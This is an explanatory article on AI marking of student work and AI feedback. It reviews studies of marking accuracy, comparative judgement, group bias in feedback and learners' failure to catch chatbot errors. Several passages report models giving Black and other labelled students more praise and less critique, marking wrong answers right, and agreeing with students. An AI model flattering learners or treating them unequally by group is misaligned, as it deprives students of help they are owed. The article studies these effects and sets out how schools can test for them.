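Markers can easily agree on whether a numerical answer is right or a plot has labels on its axes. Essays are harder because markers have to weigh relevance, argument and style against each other, and people weigh them differently. Five experienced markers read the Durham essays, and the rank correlation between pairs of markers averaged only 0.05. The models' poor result on essays is therefore weak evidence of how well they mark, since there was no agreed ranking for them to match.

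The essays also show that a small average error can be misleading. Without examples, the models' combined marks differed from each script's human average by a mean of 13.4. Adding five marked sample scripts cut the error to 3.2, less than half the typical gap between two human markers (6.8). But the rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.03, because the examples helped the models match the usual range of marks but not distinguish better essays from worse ones.

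Before testing any software, a department should have two teachers mark the same scripts without conferring. If their rankings disagree, they need to fix the task or the rubric first. For the Versailles paragraph, "good explanation" could be replaced with one mark each for a relevant cause, its effect, a statement of how the cause led to the effect, and evidence. Two readers can check each of these and will usually get the same total.

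Kay and colleagues suspect that vague rubric levels, such as "excellent" and "outstanding", contribute to the bunching of marks, but they did not test this. More detail doesn't always help. Yeadon and colleagues cite a thermodynamics exam with 252 students in which a finer rubric made AI marking less accurate.

Good answers can also lose marks under strict criteria if the rubric's author didn't expect them. Without the official solutions, all five Durham models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero. With the solutions, this fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models marked at zero rose from 9 to 12. In one case without a solution, the models rejected 9.361 yards when the textbook's answer was 9.4.

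The researchers then gave the models false solutions with, for instance, a flipped sign or an answer ten times too large. The average error of the combined marks rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a completely correct answer. The researchers had prompted them to compare the work with the solution and mark strictly, so the models were partly following instructions. But a teacher would probably write a similar prompt, and answer keys do contain mistakes. Someone should work through every question independently before the key goes into the tool.

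The answers to the physics questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not from students, and the models that marked the plots also saw the code leading up to them. The figures may be lower for real, handwritten student work.

Disagreement between models can show a teacher which marks to check, but only for some tasks. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers on which the models differed most contained 59% of the total error. On the essays, checking those with the most disagreement would find less of the error than checking essays at random.

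### Choosing the better of two texts

The best case for AI judgements of writing comes from No More Marking, which sells writing assessments to schools. As No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains, it first asked language models to mark writing against a rubric, and they sometimes made large, inexplicable errors. It then switched to comparative judgement, a method that the American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s. A judge reads two texts and picks the better one, and a program combines many such decisions into a scale. In a common version of the mathematics, each text has a quality value *q*, and the chance that text A beats text B is

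P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

If texts A and B have equal values, the chance that a judge chooses A is 50%. If A's value is 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The program looks for the values that best fit all the judges' decisions. A judge can't give both texts a middling mark, so an outstanding essay gets a high value by winning repeatedly.

The method worked with human judges before AI was involved. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, found it just as reliable as having two people mark each script and significantly quicker, as Staufenberg reported in *New method of exams marking ‘could transform’ teacher workload*.

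No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 177 UK secondary schools. Most schools left 90% of the judgements to AI. Teachers made the other 133,983, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Two people typically agree about 85% of the time. Half the disagreements were 15 points or less on a scale from about 300 to 700. Only 324 were over 80 points, or about one in 410 of the teachers' judgements. The company attributes all the very large disagreements it has seen to human error, such as a teacher undervaluing a good piece in poor handwriting.

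These results are good evidence that language models can recognise much of what teachers value in writing, on ordinary schoolwork and at a far larger scale than any university study. However, they come from the company that sells the service. The 83% also can't be compared directly with the 63% at Cambridge, because choosing at random between two texts would give 50%, and many pairs are easy to separate.

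No More Marking measures agreement by comparing each teacher's choice between two texts with the texts' final positions on a scale built mostly from AI judgements. Because the scale combines many decisions, individual errors average out. This makes the comparison a fair test of the final ranking, but not of a single AI judgement on one pair. Agreement also varies by subject, and Research Schools Network reports 77% for the company's history trial.

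Comparative judgement also has weak points. The AI has to transcribe handwritten work before judging it, and No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) acknowledges that the transcription sometimes improves a pupil's writing, which leads to a wrong judgement. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon list attempts to cheat the system, unusual answers and the effect on teaching as problems they still have to work on. Christodoulou, the company's director of education, has tried to think of ways to trick the AI judges and found none. That is reassuring, but Perelman's essays came from people who set out to break the software, and thousands of students with grades at stake would search harder than she has.

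A ranking also has to be converted into marks, because the best essay in a weak class still comes top. In summer 2026, No More Marking ran a pilot with 14 secondary schools on mock exams for GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Teachers used the exam board's mark scheme to mark a small sample, typically the equivalent of six or seven scripts each, without seeing the AI's marks. A program then shifted the AI's scale to fit the teachers' marks. This is a more elaborate version of stretching the marks of the six essays, and it too depends on the order being right. The company reports that heads of department found the marks accurate, but a comparison with independent examiners would be stronger evidence.

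### Testing a marking tool

A department that wants to test its own tool needs essays that two people have marked separately, including many very good and very weak ones. It can choose these by the first marker's marks and then compare the tool's marks with the second marker's. Suppose the essays that the first marker gave 75 average 72 from the second marker and 67 from the tool. Ordinary disagreement between markers then accounts for three of the eight marks between the first marker and the tool, and the tool accounts for the other five. With 100 essays, a result such as "60% in the right class" is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

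Some faults need separate checks. A tool may be consistently too severe or too generous. The Durham models were too severe, marking essays about 14 marks below the human average. Adding a fixed number of marks corrects this, provided that the tool is equally severe on everyone, which needs to be tested separately across student groups. A tool may also show a halo effect, where a general impression of the work affects the marks for every criterion. One way to check for this is to add spelling mistakes to an essay, change nothing else, and see whether the mark for content falls.

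The department should keep the essays and the human marks so that it can repeat the test when the model changes. Newer models have already replaced those that marked the psychology, bioscience and physics essays, and Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. GPT-5 mini was closer than GPT-4.1 to the human scores on the school essays, but further from them on essays by learners of English. In *Bias Bytes Special Edition*, Hedlund had several tools, including Claude Opus 4.7 (a later version than the one in the Cambridge study), mark the same piece of work. The marks ranged from the bottom of grade 3 to grade 7. This was one blogger's informal test, so it can't show how often such gaps occur, but any school can repeat it in an afternoon.

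## Testing whether feedback differs by student group

A tool can write accurate comments and still treat students unequally. Suppose two students hand in the same paragraph on the Treaty of Versailles. One gets the comment "Now show how anger about reparations turned into votes", and the other gets "Your sense of injustice really comes through". Only the first comment helps with the paragraph's main problem. In ordinary use, students hand in different work, so nobody sees two such comments side by side. A school has to set up the comparison with a paired-prompt test.

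### How a student's background reaches the tool

A prompt reveals a student's group most directly through a label, such as "The student is an English language learner". Few teachers would type in a student's race, but *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) points out that learning platforms often hold records of language status, past achievement and demographics, which a connected feedback tool could use. A name, a pronoun or the mention of a girls' school is a less direct cue. The student's writing can also contain cues, such as dialect, slang or the grammar of someone still learning English, and these remain even if a school deletes labels and names from the prompt.

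A stated race, a name or unusual grammar can each change a comment. Sparks (2026) explains in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that a model treats everything in the prompt as relevant, whereas a teacher can decide that a Spanish-sounding name has nothing to do with an essay about Mars. If "Hispanic" often appeared near "family" and "culture" in the training text, adding it to the prompt makes those words more likely in the comment. For a name to have the same effect, the model must also have learned which groups tend to use it. Unusual grammar could lower a mark even if the model made no guess about the writer's group, if similar grammar appeared mostly in careless or low-rated writing.

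Experiments have shown the last step in this account, that the comments change when researchers change only the label. The link to the training text is an inference. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is plausible because researchers have found similar habits in teachers, but the study did not trace any comment to its source. The human ratings that developers use in later training could also contribute.

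### 600 essays with different labels

Tan and colleagues asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old. Half the essays discussed whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers then repeated the request for each essay twelve times, each time adding a different sentence about the student, such as "The student is female". This produced 13 sets of comments on each essay from each model, or 31,200 in all.

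The researchers counted words to find differences in such a large amount of text. For race, gender, achievement and motivation, they compared feedback for students with contrasting descriptions, such as Black and White. For students labelled as English learners or as having a learning disability, they compared the feedback with feedback written without a label.

Suppose "spelling" accounts for 300 of 100,000 words in feedback with the English-learner label and 150 of 100,000 without it. The difference in log-odds is

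ln(300 / 99,700) − ln(150 / 99,850) ≈ 0.69

A value of 0 would mean that the word was equally common in both sets, and 0.69 means that the label doubled its odds. Dividing this value by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, gives a z-score. Here the standard error is about √(1/300 + 1/150) = 0.1, so z is about 6.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If a rare word appeared three times in one set and once in the other, its odds would triple, but z would be only about 1, which is no real evidence of a difference. The researchers' version also adds an amount based on the word's overall frequency to both counts, which stops rare words from producing extreme results.

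For each label, Tan and colleagues excluded common words such as "the" and words about the essay topics. Of the words that passed the threshold in more than one model, the 20 with the highest z-scores are the label's "marked words". The last two columns of the table show the percentage of words in the feedback that were marked words, again excluding common and topic words.

| Label | More common with the label | Less common | Marked words, no label | Marked words, with label |
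|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, English | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter, simpler, let's | analysis, reasoning, argument | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | English, cultural, family, vocabulary | evidence, claim, reasoning | 1.7% | 3.7% |
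| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, counterargument | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, feel | explain, specific, claim, data | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | nuanced, clarity, structure | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Low achievement | spelling, error, unclear, proofread | nuanced, depth, exploring | 10.6% | 13.0% |

The English-learner label raised the share of marked words from 4.9% to 8.7% of counted words. The label "Black" raised the share of words marked for Black students from 1.0% to 2.9%, which is nearly triple but only about two more words in every 100. The label "White" also raised the share of these words, from 1.0% to 1.4%, which suggests that any mention of race brings in some of this language.

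When the prompt did not label the student, the tool also wrote more as it would for a weak student than for a strong one. Words marked for low achievers made up 10.6% of this feedback, compared with 6.4% when the prompt described the student as exceeding the standards. Tan told The Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

### Praise in place of criticism

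When the prompt described a student as Black instead of White, the models praised the essay more and criticised it less, even for spelling and grammar. One comment for a Black student began "Your personal story is powerful!" A typical comment for a White student was a request for more specific evidence from the article. Students described as unmotivated or as having a learning disability also got more encouragement and less analysis.

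Praise does harm when it replaces advice on how to improve, although encouragement can help a student keep going and many teachers deliberately acknowledge students' experiences. A student who is told that the Versailles paragraph is powerful has little reason to revise it, and will probably hand it in without explaining how anger turned into votes. If one student gets praise and another gets advice on every draft for a year, they will have had very different amounts of practice in building an argument, even if they started with identical work. The one who got less help is unlikely to complain, because all the comments were friendly. Tanya Baker, who heads the National Writing Project, an American non-profit organisation, told The Hechinger Report she was worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

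English learners are disadvantaged in a different way. A reminder to capitalise "I" is correct and may be needed, but a student who gets mainly reminders like this learns little about using evidence. The student may also be less able to notice when a correction is wrong.

No students read the feedback in this study, so the study can't show how much less they would learn. The argument that they would learn less is based on other research, such as the meta-analyses on explanations and hints that Meyer and colleagues cite.

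### How far to trust the figures

The prompt may have made the effect larger. It contained an instruction to give feedback that would "best address the student's needs", followed by a detail such as the student being Black. A model could reasonably treat this as a request to use that detail. A tool that receives the same fact as one of many fields in a student profile might use it less.

The increases in the table are probably somewhat too large, because Tan and colleagues used the same feedback to choose the marked words and to measure how common those words were. They do not discuss this problem. If a set of comments were split into two piles at random, some words would happen to be more common in the first pile. Picking the 20 words that most favored that pile and counting them again would show a difference, even though it arose by chance. Choosing the words from the feedback on half the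 essays and counting them in the feedback on the other half would solve the problem.

However, chance can't explain most of the English-learner result. The researchers also made separate word lists for the community service essays and the Mars essays. For achievement, language, disability and motivation, the two lists shared 63% to 72% of their words, whereas they would have been mostly different if the words had come from random variation. For race and gender, the overlap was only 24% to 38%, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. The rise from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students is therefore a less reliable guide to other assignments.

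All four models are also old. Sparks notes that the study did not include ChatGPT 5.5, Muse Spark or Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have already released successors to those. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models generally improve, and cite research in which models that avoided openly biased statements still made biased associations. That research is a good reason to test current models, but it can't show how large the effect is in them.

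### Names and gendered words

Tan and colleagues also replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. The feedback contained more of the words marked for Black students when the name was common among Black Americans, and slightly more of the words marked for learning disability and low motivation when the name wasn't typically White or male. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the labels.

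Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested gender more thoroughly, with 600 student essays and six models. In one experiment, they told the models in the prompt that the essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school, with matching pronouns. In the other, they gave no information about the author but swapped gendered words inside the essays, from male to female in 300 and from female to male in the other 300.

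Instead of counting words, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two pieces of feedback is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. To see whether a distance was larger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the feedback between the groups 5,000 times and recalculated it.

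The information about John and Emily changed the feedback from three of the six models. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini (0.20 standard deviations), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and large for Llama 3 8B (1.19). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference. Because the name, pronoun and type of school changed together, the effect of each cannot be separated.

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, while the reverse had almost no effect. The shifts were small. For GPT-5 mini, two rounds of feedback on the same unaltered essays were 0.16 apart, and the swap added only 0.009 to that distance. Du and colleagues see the one-way result as a sign of bias, but the swaps may also have changed the content. Some students had written about the Seagoing Cowboys, whom they had read about in class, and the altered essays called them "Seagoing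 Cowgirls". Feedback that quoted or questioned this phrase would differ for reasons unrelated to gender bias.

Distance also can't show which student got better feedback. The researchers therefore examined samples from two of the models whose feedback had changed most, and concluded that boys got more choice ("you could") and girls more orders ("avoid"). Their counts only weakly support this. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, wording that offered a choice made up 28.0 of every 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so Emily got more of it than the student whose gender the prompt left open. The difference was clearer in how personally Llama addressed the student. Its use of words such as "you" rose from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words after the swap from male to female words.

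### Behaviour plans from two commercial products

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) published an assessment of AI assistants for teachers that included a paired-prompt test of MagicSchool and Google's Gemini in Google Classroom. The task was to write a plan for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, so the results concern behaviour management and not feedback on work. The testers ran the same prompt 50 times with names suggesting a White student and 50 times with names suggesting a Black student, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*.

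Gemini's plan for Annie included "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. Its plan for Lakeesha included "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan included defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, but not positive reinforcement. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said the plans for Black students looked "pretty good" one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole sets.

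Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, but Google turned off teachers' shortcut to these plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already warned users about bias and told them not to enter students' names. The disagreement is hard to judge from a few examples, because plans vary from one run to the next and a pattern across 100 plans may not show up in a handful. Readers who can't see the students' names could settle it by scoring a new set of plans against criteria both sides had agreed on beforehand.

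### When the writing is the only clue

A model may also mark groups differently when the prompt contains no information about the student. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score 13,121 school essays that people had already marked from 1 to 6. Both work at ETS, the test-maker that developed e-rater. The Hechinger Report, which saw a draft, reported that GPT-4o averaged 2.8 and the human raters 3.7. For Asian American students, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students.

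Johnson and Zhang could not explain the extra loss, but central tendency bias may account for some of it, because a tool that rarely gives top marks lowers scores most for the group that earned the most of them. Asian American students had written the best essays on average, and GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, whereas people had given 732.

A later study, *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same penalty. GPT-4o marked about 5,200 essays from another collection, this time with a prompt that included a sample essay for each mark and the percentage of essays that usually got it. Its average for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. It gave Black students lower marks than Asian students, but so did the human raters. The paper describes the bias as minimal and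 the bunching of marks as the bigger problem. However, it treats a difference as important only if it is at least half a standard deviation. The extra quarter-point loss in the ETS study would be roughly half that size, so effects of that kind could still exist for some groups.

In August 2026, ETS researchers Badola, Zhang and Li reported on whether models can tell a writer's race from the writing. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (2026), they showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays by students from one of five racial or ethnic groups, then asked the models to infer the group and write new essays in the same style. The models guessed correctly for about a third of the usable essays, which is better than the 20% expected by chance but still poor. Adding the new essays to the training data of a separate scoring program could reduce that program's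 bias, even when the guess had been wrong.

Training a scoring program on human marks can also widen existing gaps between student groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), by researchers at ETS and the University of Georgia, describes programs that underrate English learners who know as much as their classmates but express it differently. On California science tests, adding computer-generated answers to the training data reduced this error for high-scoring English learners.

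All these comparisons are difficult because groups may differ in how well they write as well as in how the tool treats them. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tried to separate the two using 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came equally from speakers of 11 languages, and human raters had placed each one in a low, medium or high band. Gayed scored them with Google's open model Gemma 3, further trained on 480 marked essays. Within each band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model put 52% of the European group's in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

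The mix of languages in the 480 training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers relatively harshly and Spanish speakers generously. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to features of the writing that the rubric doesn't cover, or essays in the same band may differ in quality. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, so if most German speakers in it were near the top, their essays deserved higher scores than others in the band.

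Gayed's tables offer some support for the second explanation. The share of essays in the high band ranged from 17% for Japanese speakers to 61% for German speakers. Ranking the 11 languages by this share gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generous the model was within bands (the rank correlation is about 0.96). Hindi speakers, whom Gayed does not count in the European group, came near the top of both lists. This pattern would arise if the model were detecting real differences in skill, but it doesn't rule out some bias.

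Rewriting the same answer in different styles avoids this problem. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions and made three altered versions of each. They told two models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. Both models still took marks off on the 20 essay questions.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B, marks lost out of 10 | Qwen 2.5 72B, marks lost out of 10 |
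|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Phrasing typical of non-native speakers | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming the penalties were small, and only one was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that tools penalise informal writing because it appears mostly alongside low-quality content in training text. They also wrote all the essays themselves, and turning a formal argument into slang can make it less precise, so some of the lost marks may have been fair. Even so, a school shouldn't assume that a tool will ignore style when told to.

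### Teachers are biased too

Teachers also give unequal feedback. Tan and colleagues summarise earlier research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism, partly because they feared appearing racist. Other studies found that teachers expected less of girls in mathematics, students with learning disabilities and English learners. The models' feedback showed much the same patterns, so a biased tool could be no worse than the teacher it replaces. But Tan and colleagues did not have teachers comment on the same 600 essays under the same labels, so their results can't show whether teachers or models are fairer.

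The AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes a trial that could help test for differences in marks, though not in comments. Sofoklis Goulas and two colleagues planned to have 3,000 teachers each mark a student's handwritten answers, labelled with a randomly chosen student name. A third of the teachers would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant the researchers had set up to be either fair or harsh. The trial was due to end in July 2026, and the registry lists no results.

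Bias in software has a wider reach than bias in teachers, because one popular model can bring the same bias to thousands of classrooms, whereas a student's teachers may have different biases. Software bias is also much easier to measure. In a few minutes, a school can send a tool the same essay with ten different descriptions of the student, but a teacher who has read an essay can't reread it as if someone else had written it.

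### When adapting feedback is legitimate

Good teachers adapt their feedback to the student, and Tan and colleagues accept that this may be better than ignoring students' circumstances. Adapting AI feedback is easiest to justify when the prompt describes a need or a goal instead of a type of person. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks she might enter that a student usually writes one to three sentences and is working towards four or five. Any student who writes that much could get the same help. A label such as "unmotivated" doesn't show what the student needs to learn, and Sacurom said she would never judge writing skill by motivation.

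Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to tell these tools about students' learning needs, but not to use them to write behaviour plans. A need can come from a disability, and meeting it may be a legal duty. If a student finds long texts hard, the teacher can instruct the tool to "make one point per comment, in short sentences". If the teacher writes only "The student has a learning disability", the tool has no instruction on how to adapt its feedback. In Tan's experiment, a tool given this description often advised the student to write shorter, simpler sentences, which makes the writing task easier when the student may only have needed feedback that was easier to read.

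The goal should stay the same unless a teacher decides to change it. Feedback for an English learner can use plain words and explain a recurring verb mistake, as long as it also points out that the paragraph never connects anger with votes. Similarly, Torney told Prothero that easier texts sometimes help struggling readers, but students who get nothing else for a whole year won't progress towards the texts their classmates read.

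### Running the test in a school

A school can run a paired-prompt test with about 100 pieces of old work. It should first find out what student information the tool receives, such as names or profile fields, and then submit each piece in versions that differ in only one of these items. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a research review, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's race and social background, but also on the order of the prompts in the conversation. Each version therefore needs a new conversation. The school should also submit some essays twice unchanged, as Du and colleagues did with 300, to see how much the feedback varies by chance.

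Teachers who can't see the labels then decide whether each comment addresses the main weakness of the work. Suppose 70 of the 100 comments without a label do so, but only 55 of those with the label. The essays that matter are those where the two comments differ:

| | Labelled comment addresses the weakness | Labelled comment misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlabelled comment addresses the weakness** | 45 | 25 |
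| **Unlabelled comment misses it** | 10 | 20 |

If the label had no effect, the 35 essays with different results should split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A small trial can easily miss a serious difference. In a trial of 20 essays, the same rates would give a split of 5 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 45% of the time.

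Testing many labels raises the risk of a false alarm. If a school tests ten labels that have no effect and flags any difference that would have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. It should repeat the test with new essays before acting on any worrying result.

If a label makes the feedback worse, the simplest solution is to stop sending it to the tool. To check whether the student's own language also affects the feedback, someone can correct the grammar in a sample of essays without changing the argument, then compare the comments on both versions. If the corrected essays get more help with their arguments, the tool is giving language learners less help with their ideas. Teachers should then write that part of the feedback themselves until a new prompt or model passes the same test.

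## Finding out whether students notice wrong feedback

Students who use a tool alone have to catch its wrong comments themselves. Suppose a tool responds to the Versailles paragraph with "You explain clearly how anger about reparations brought Hitler to power." The paragraph doesn't explain this, but a student who could see that would probably have added the explanation before asking for feedback. To spot the error, the student needs the knowledge that the feedback should supply.

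Tiffany Li, who studies education technology at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, says in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) that chatbots sound "very eloquent and confident" and that people mistake this for competence. To measure how often learners are misled, Li and other researchers have planted errors and observed how learners responded.

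### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for an online lesson in introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. As they worked through practice problems, they could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook and search the web. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it. Few students doing homework have this much help or reason to check a chatbot's answers.

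Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also harmed learners' learning and their confidence in their own ability.

The 15% may understate how many errors people noticed, because some don't bother to report the mistakes they see. In an earlier study with a similar button, 17 of 36 students admitted to this. But if most of the statistics learners had noticed the errors without reporting them, their accuracy probably would not have halved. The study was also quasi-experimental: the researchers did not fully control who encountered which errors and had to adjust statistically for differences between learners. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

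Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner with no beliefs about standard deviations, or with wrong ones, may not notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

Participants who had used chatbots less, and those whose first language wasn't English, were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy fell most among women and among participants who knew little statistics beforehand. The result for non-native speakers is especially worrying because models already tend to give English learners less help with their arguments.

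### When all the feedback was wrong

An experiment with mathematics feedback seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners on a tutoring platform to four groups and gave each learner twelve problems. The first group received accurate feedback from a language model. In the second group half the feedback contained errors, in the third all of it did, and the fourth got no feedback.

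Learners whose feedback was entirely accurate improved significantly between tests taken before and after the lessons. So did learners whose feedback always contained errors, and both groups gained more than the group given no feedback. The researchers report no significant gain for the group in which half the feedback was wrong.

Learners who received only wrong feedback probably noticed the errors. They spent more time on the problems than those without feedback, felt more confused, and rated the feedback as less accurate than the other groups did. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the mistakes made them think harder. In mathematics, learners can often check feedback by redoing the calculation, and they will stop believing it if they find it wrong several times in a row. The statistics learners received factual errors about a topic they were just starting, and redoing a calculation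 won't always reveal a false statement about what a term means.

The two studies also measured different things. The drop from over 60% to under 30% was on practice problems that people worked on while using the faulty chatbot, whereas the mathematics study measured improvement from one test to the next. A learner could get a practice problem wrong because of a false hint and still learn something from the session. This can't fully explain the different results, though, because Li and colleagues also found harm to learning.

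The mathematics test used the same two questions for each lesson before and after, so learners could remember a question and try a different answer the second time. The group with no feedback had the same chance, so repetition alone doesn't explain why two of the feedback groups gained more. But the test didn't measure whether learners could apply the method to a new problem, and with only two questions, one more right answer raises a learner's score for the lesson by 50 percentage points. Feedback with an error may also have contained enough correct steps to be of some help.

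The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is the most relevant to schools, because real tools mix right and wrong comments. Comments that turn out to be right give students a reason to believe the others. Students using a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would have even more reason to trust it and fewer chances to become suspicious. Still, the groups averaged only 63 people, so a real gain in one of them could have gone undetected.

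The study supports no conclusion about whether learners found wrong feedback useful, because its published summary contradicts itself. According to one sentence, learners who received only faulty feedback rated it as more useful than the other feedback groups rated theirs, but according to another, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

### Wrong answers marked right

Some errors are harder to notice than others. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects of marking a wrong answer right and marking a right answer wrong. Students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did. A fairly simple program, not a language model, marked the explanations. It was about 87% accurate in normal use, so to produce more errors the researchers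 had it mark two questions right and two wrong whatever the student wrote.

After each answer, students saw the mark and some example answers, so a careful reader might notice if the mark was wrong. They then answered altered versions of the same questions, such as one with a "less than" sign changed to "greater than". The analysis covered 36 students in an online survey and 29 in interviews, where they talked through their reasoning. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often students got the altered question right.

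| Student's first answer | Mark it received | Altered question right, survey | Altered question right, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 16% | 29% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Right | Wrong | 36% | 62% |

In the survey, students who had answered wrongly had a 75% chance of recognising their mistake when the program marked the answer wrong, but a 20% chance when it marked the answer right. Many students skimmed or skipped the examples once they had seen a good mark. One said that without reading them, they would have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right." Others read the examples and decided that their wrong answer was similar enough. After having a wrong answer marked right, students gave 91 wrong answers to altered questions, and in 55 of these they repeated the original mistake or made more mistakes.

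A language model's tendency to agree with students is especially harmful because students have less reason to check unearned praise than any other kind of error.

In the survey, students with higher grades caught about 18% of the wrong answers marked right, compared with 28% for students with lower grades. The researchers suspect that students with higher grades were more confident in their wrong answers. The chance of getting the altered question right fell from 45% to 19% for students with higher grades and from 24% to 11% for those with lower grades, a drop of more than half in both groups.

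Talking through the answers seems to have helped. Interviewed students had a 37% chance of recognising a wrong answer that the program had marked right, nearly double the figure in the survey. When the program marked a right answer wrong, there was no clear effect on interviewed students' later answers, whereas survey students' later answers got substantially worse. Students chose which version to take part in, so talking aloud may not explain the difference. But a teacher could easily try something similar by asking students to write one sentence on how their answer differs from the example, whatever mark they received.

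### Does experience teach students when to doubt?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that using a bad tool teaches people to distrust it only if something else shows them the right answers. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

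In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 123 psychology students, who saw the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, as did 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong all four times before. The researchers had chosen a question on which each student felt unsure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

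These students had noticed that the adviser was unreliable. They rated how often it said something wrong at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7, while students with the reliable adviser rated theirs at 3.0. A general sense that a tool makes mistakes therefore isn't enough to protect students, who must also recognise specific mistakes.

When participants never saw the correct answers, the adviser's record no longer mattered. Overall, people adopted a consistently wrong adviser's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right adviser's answer 38% of the time. Everyone had been told in the instructions that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

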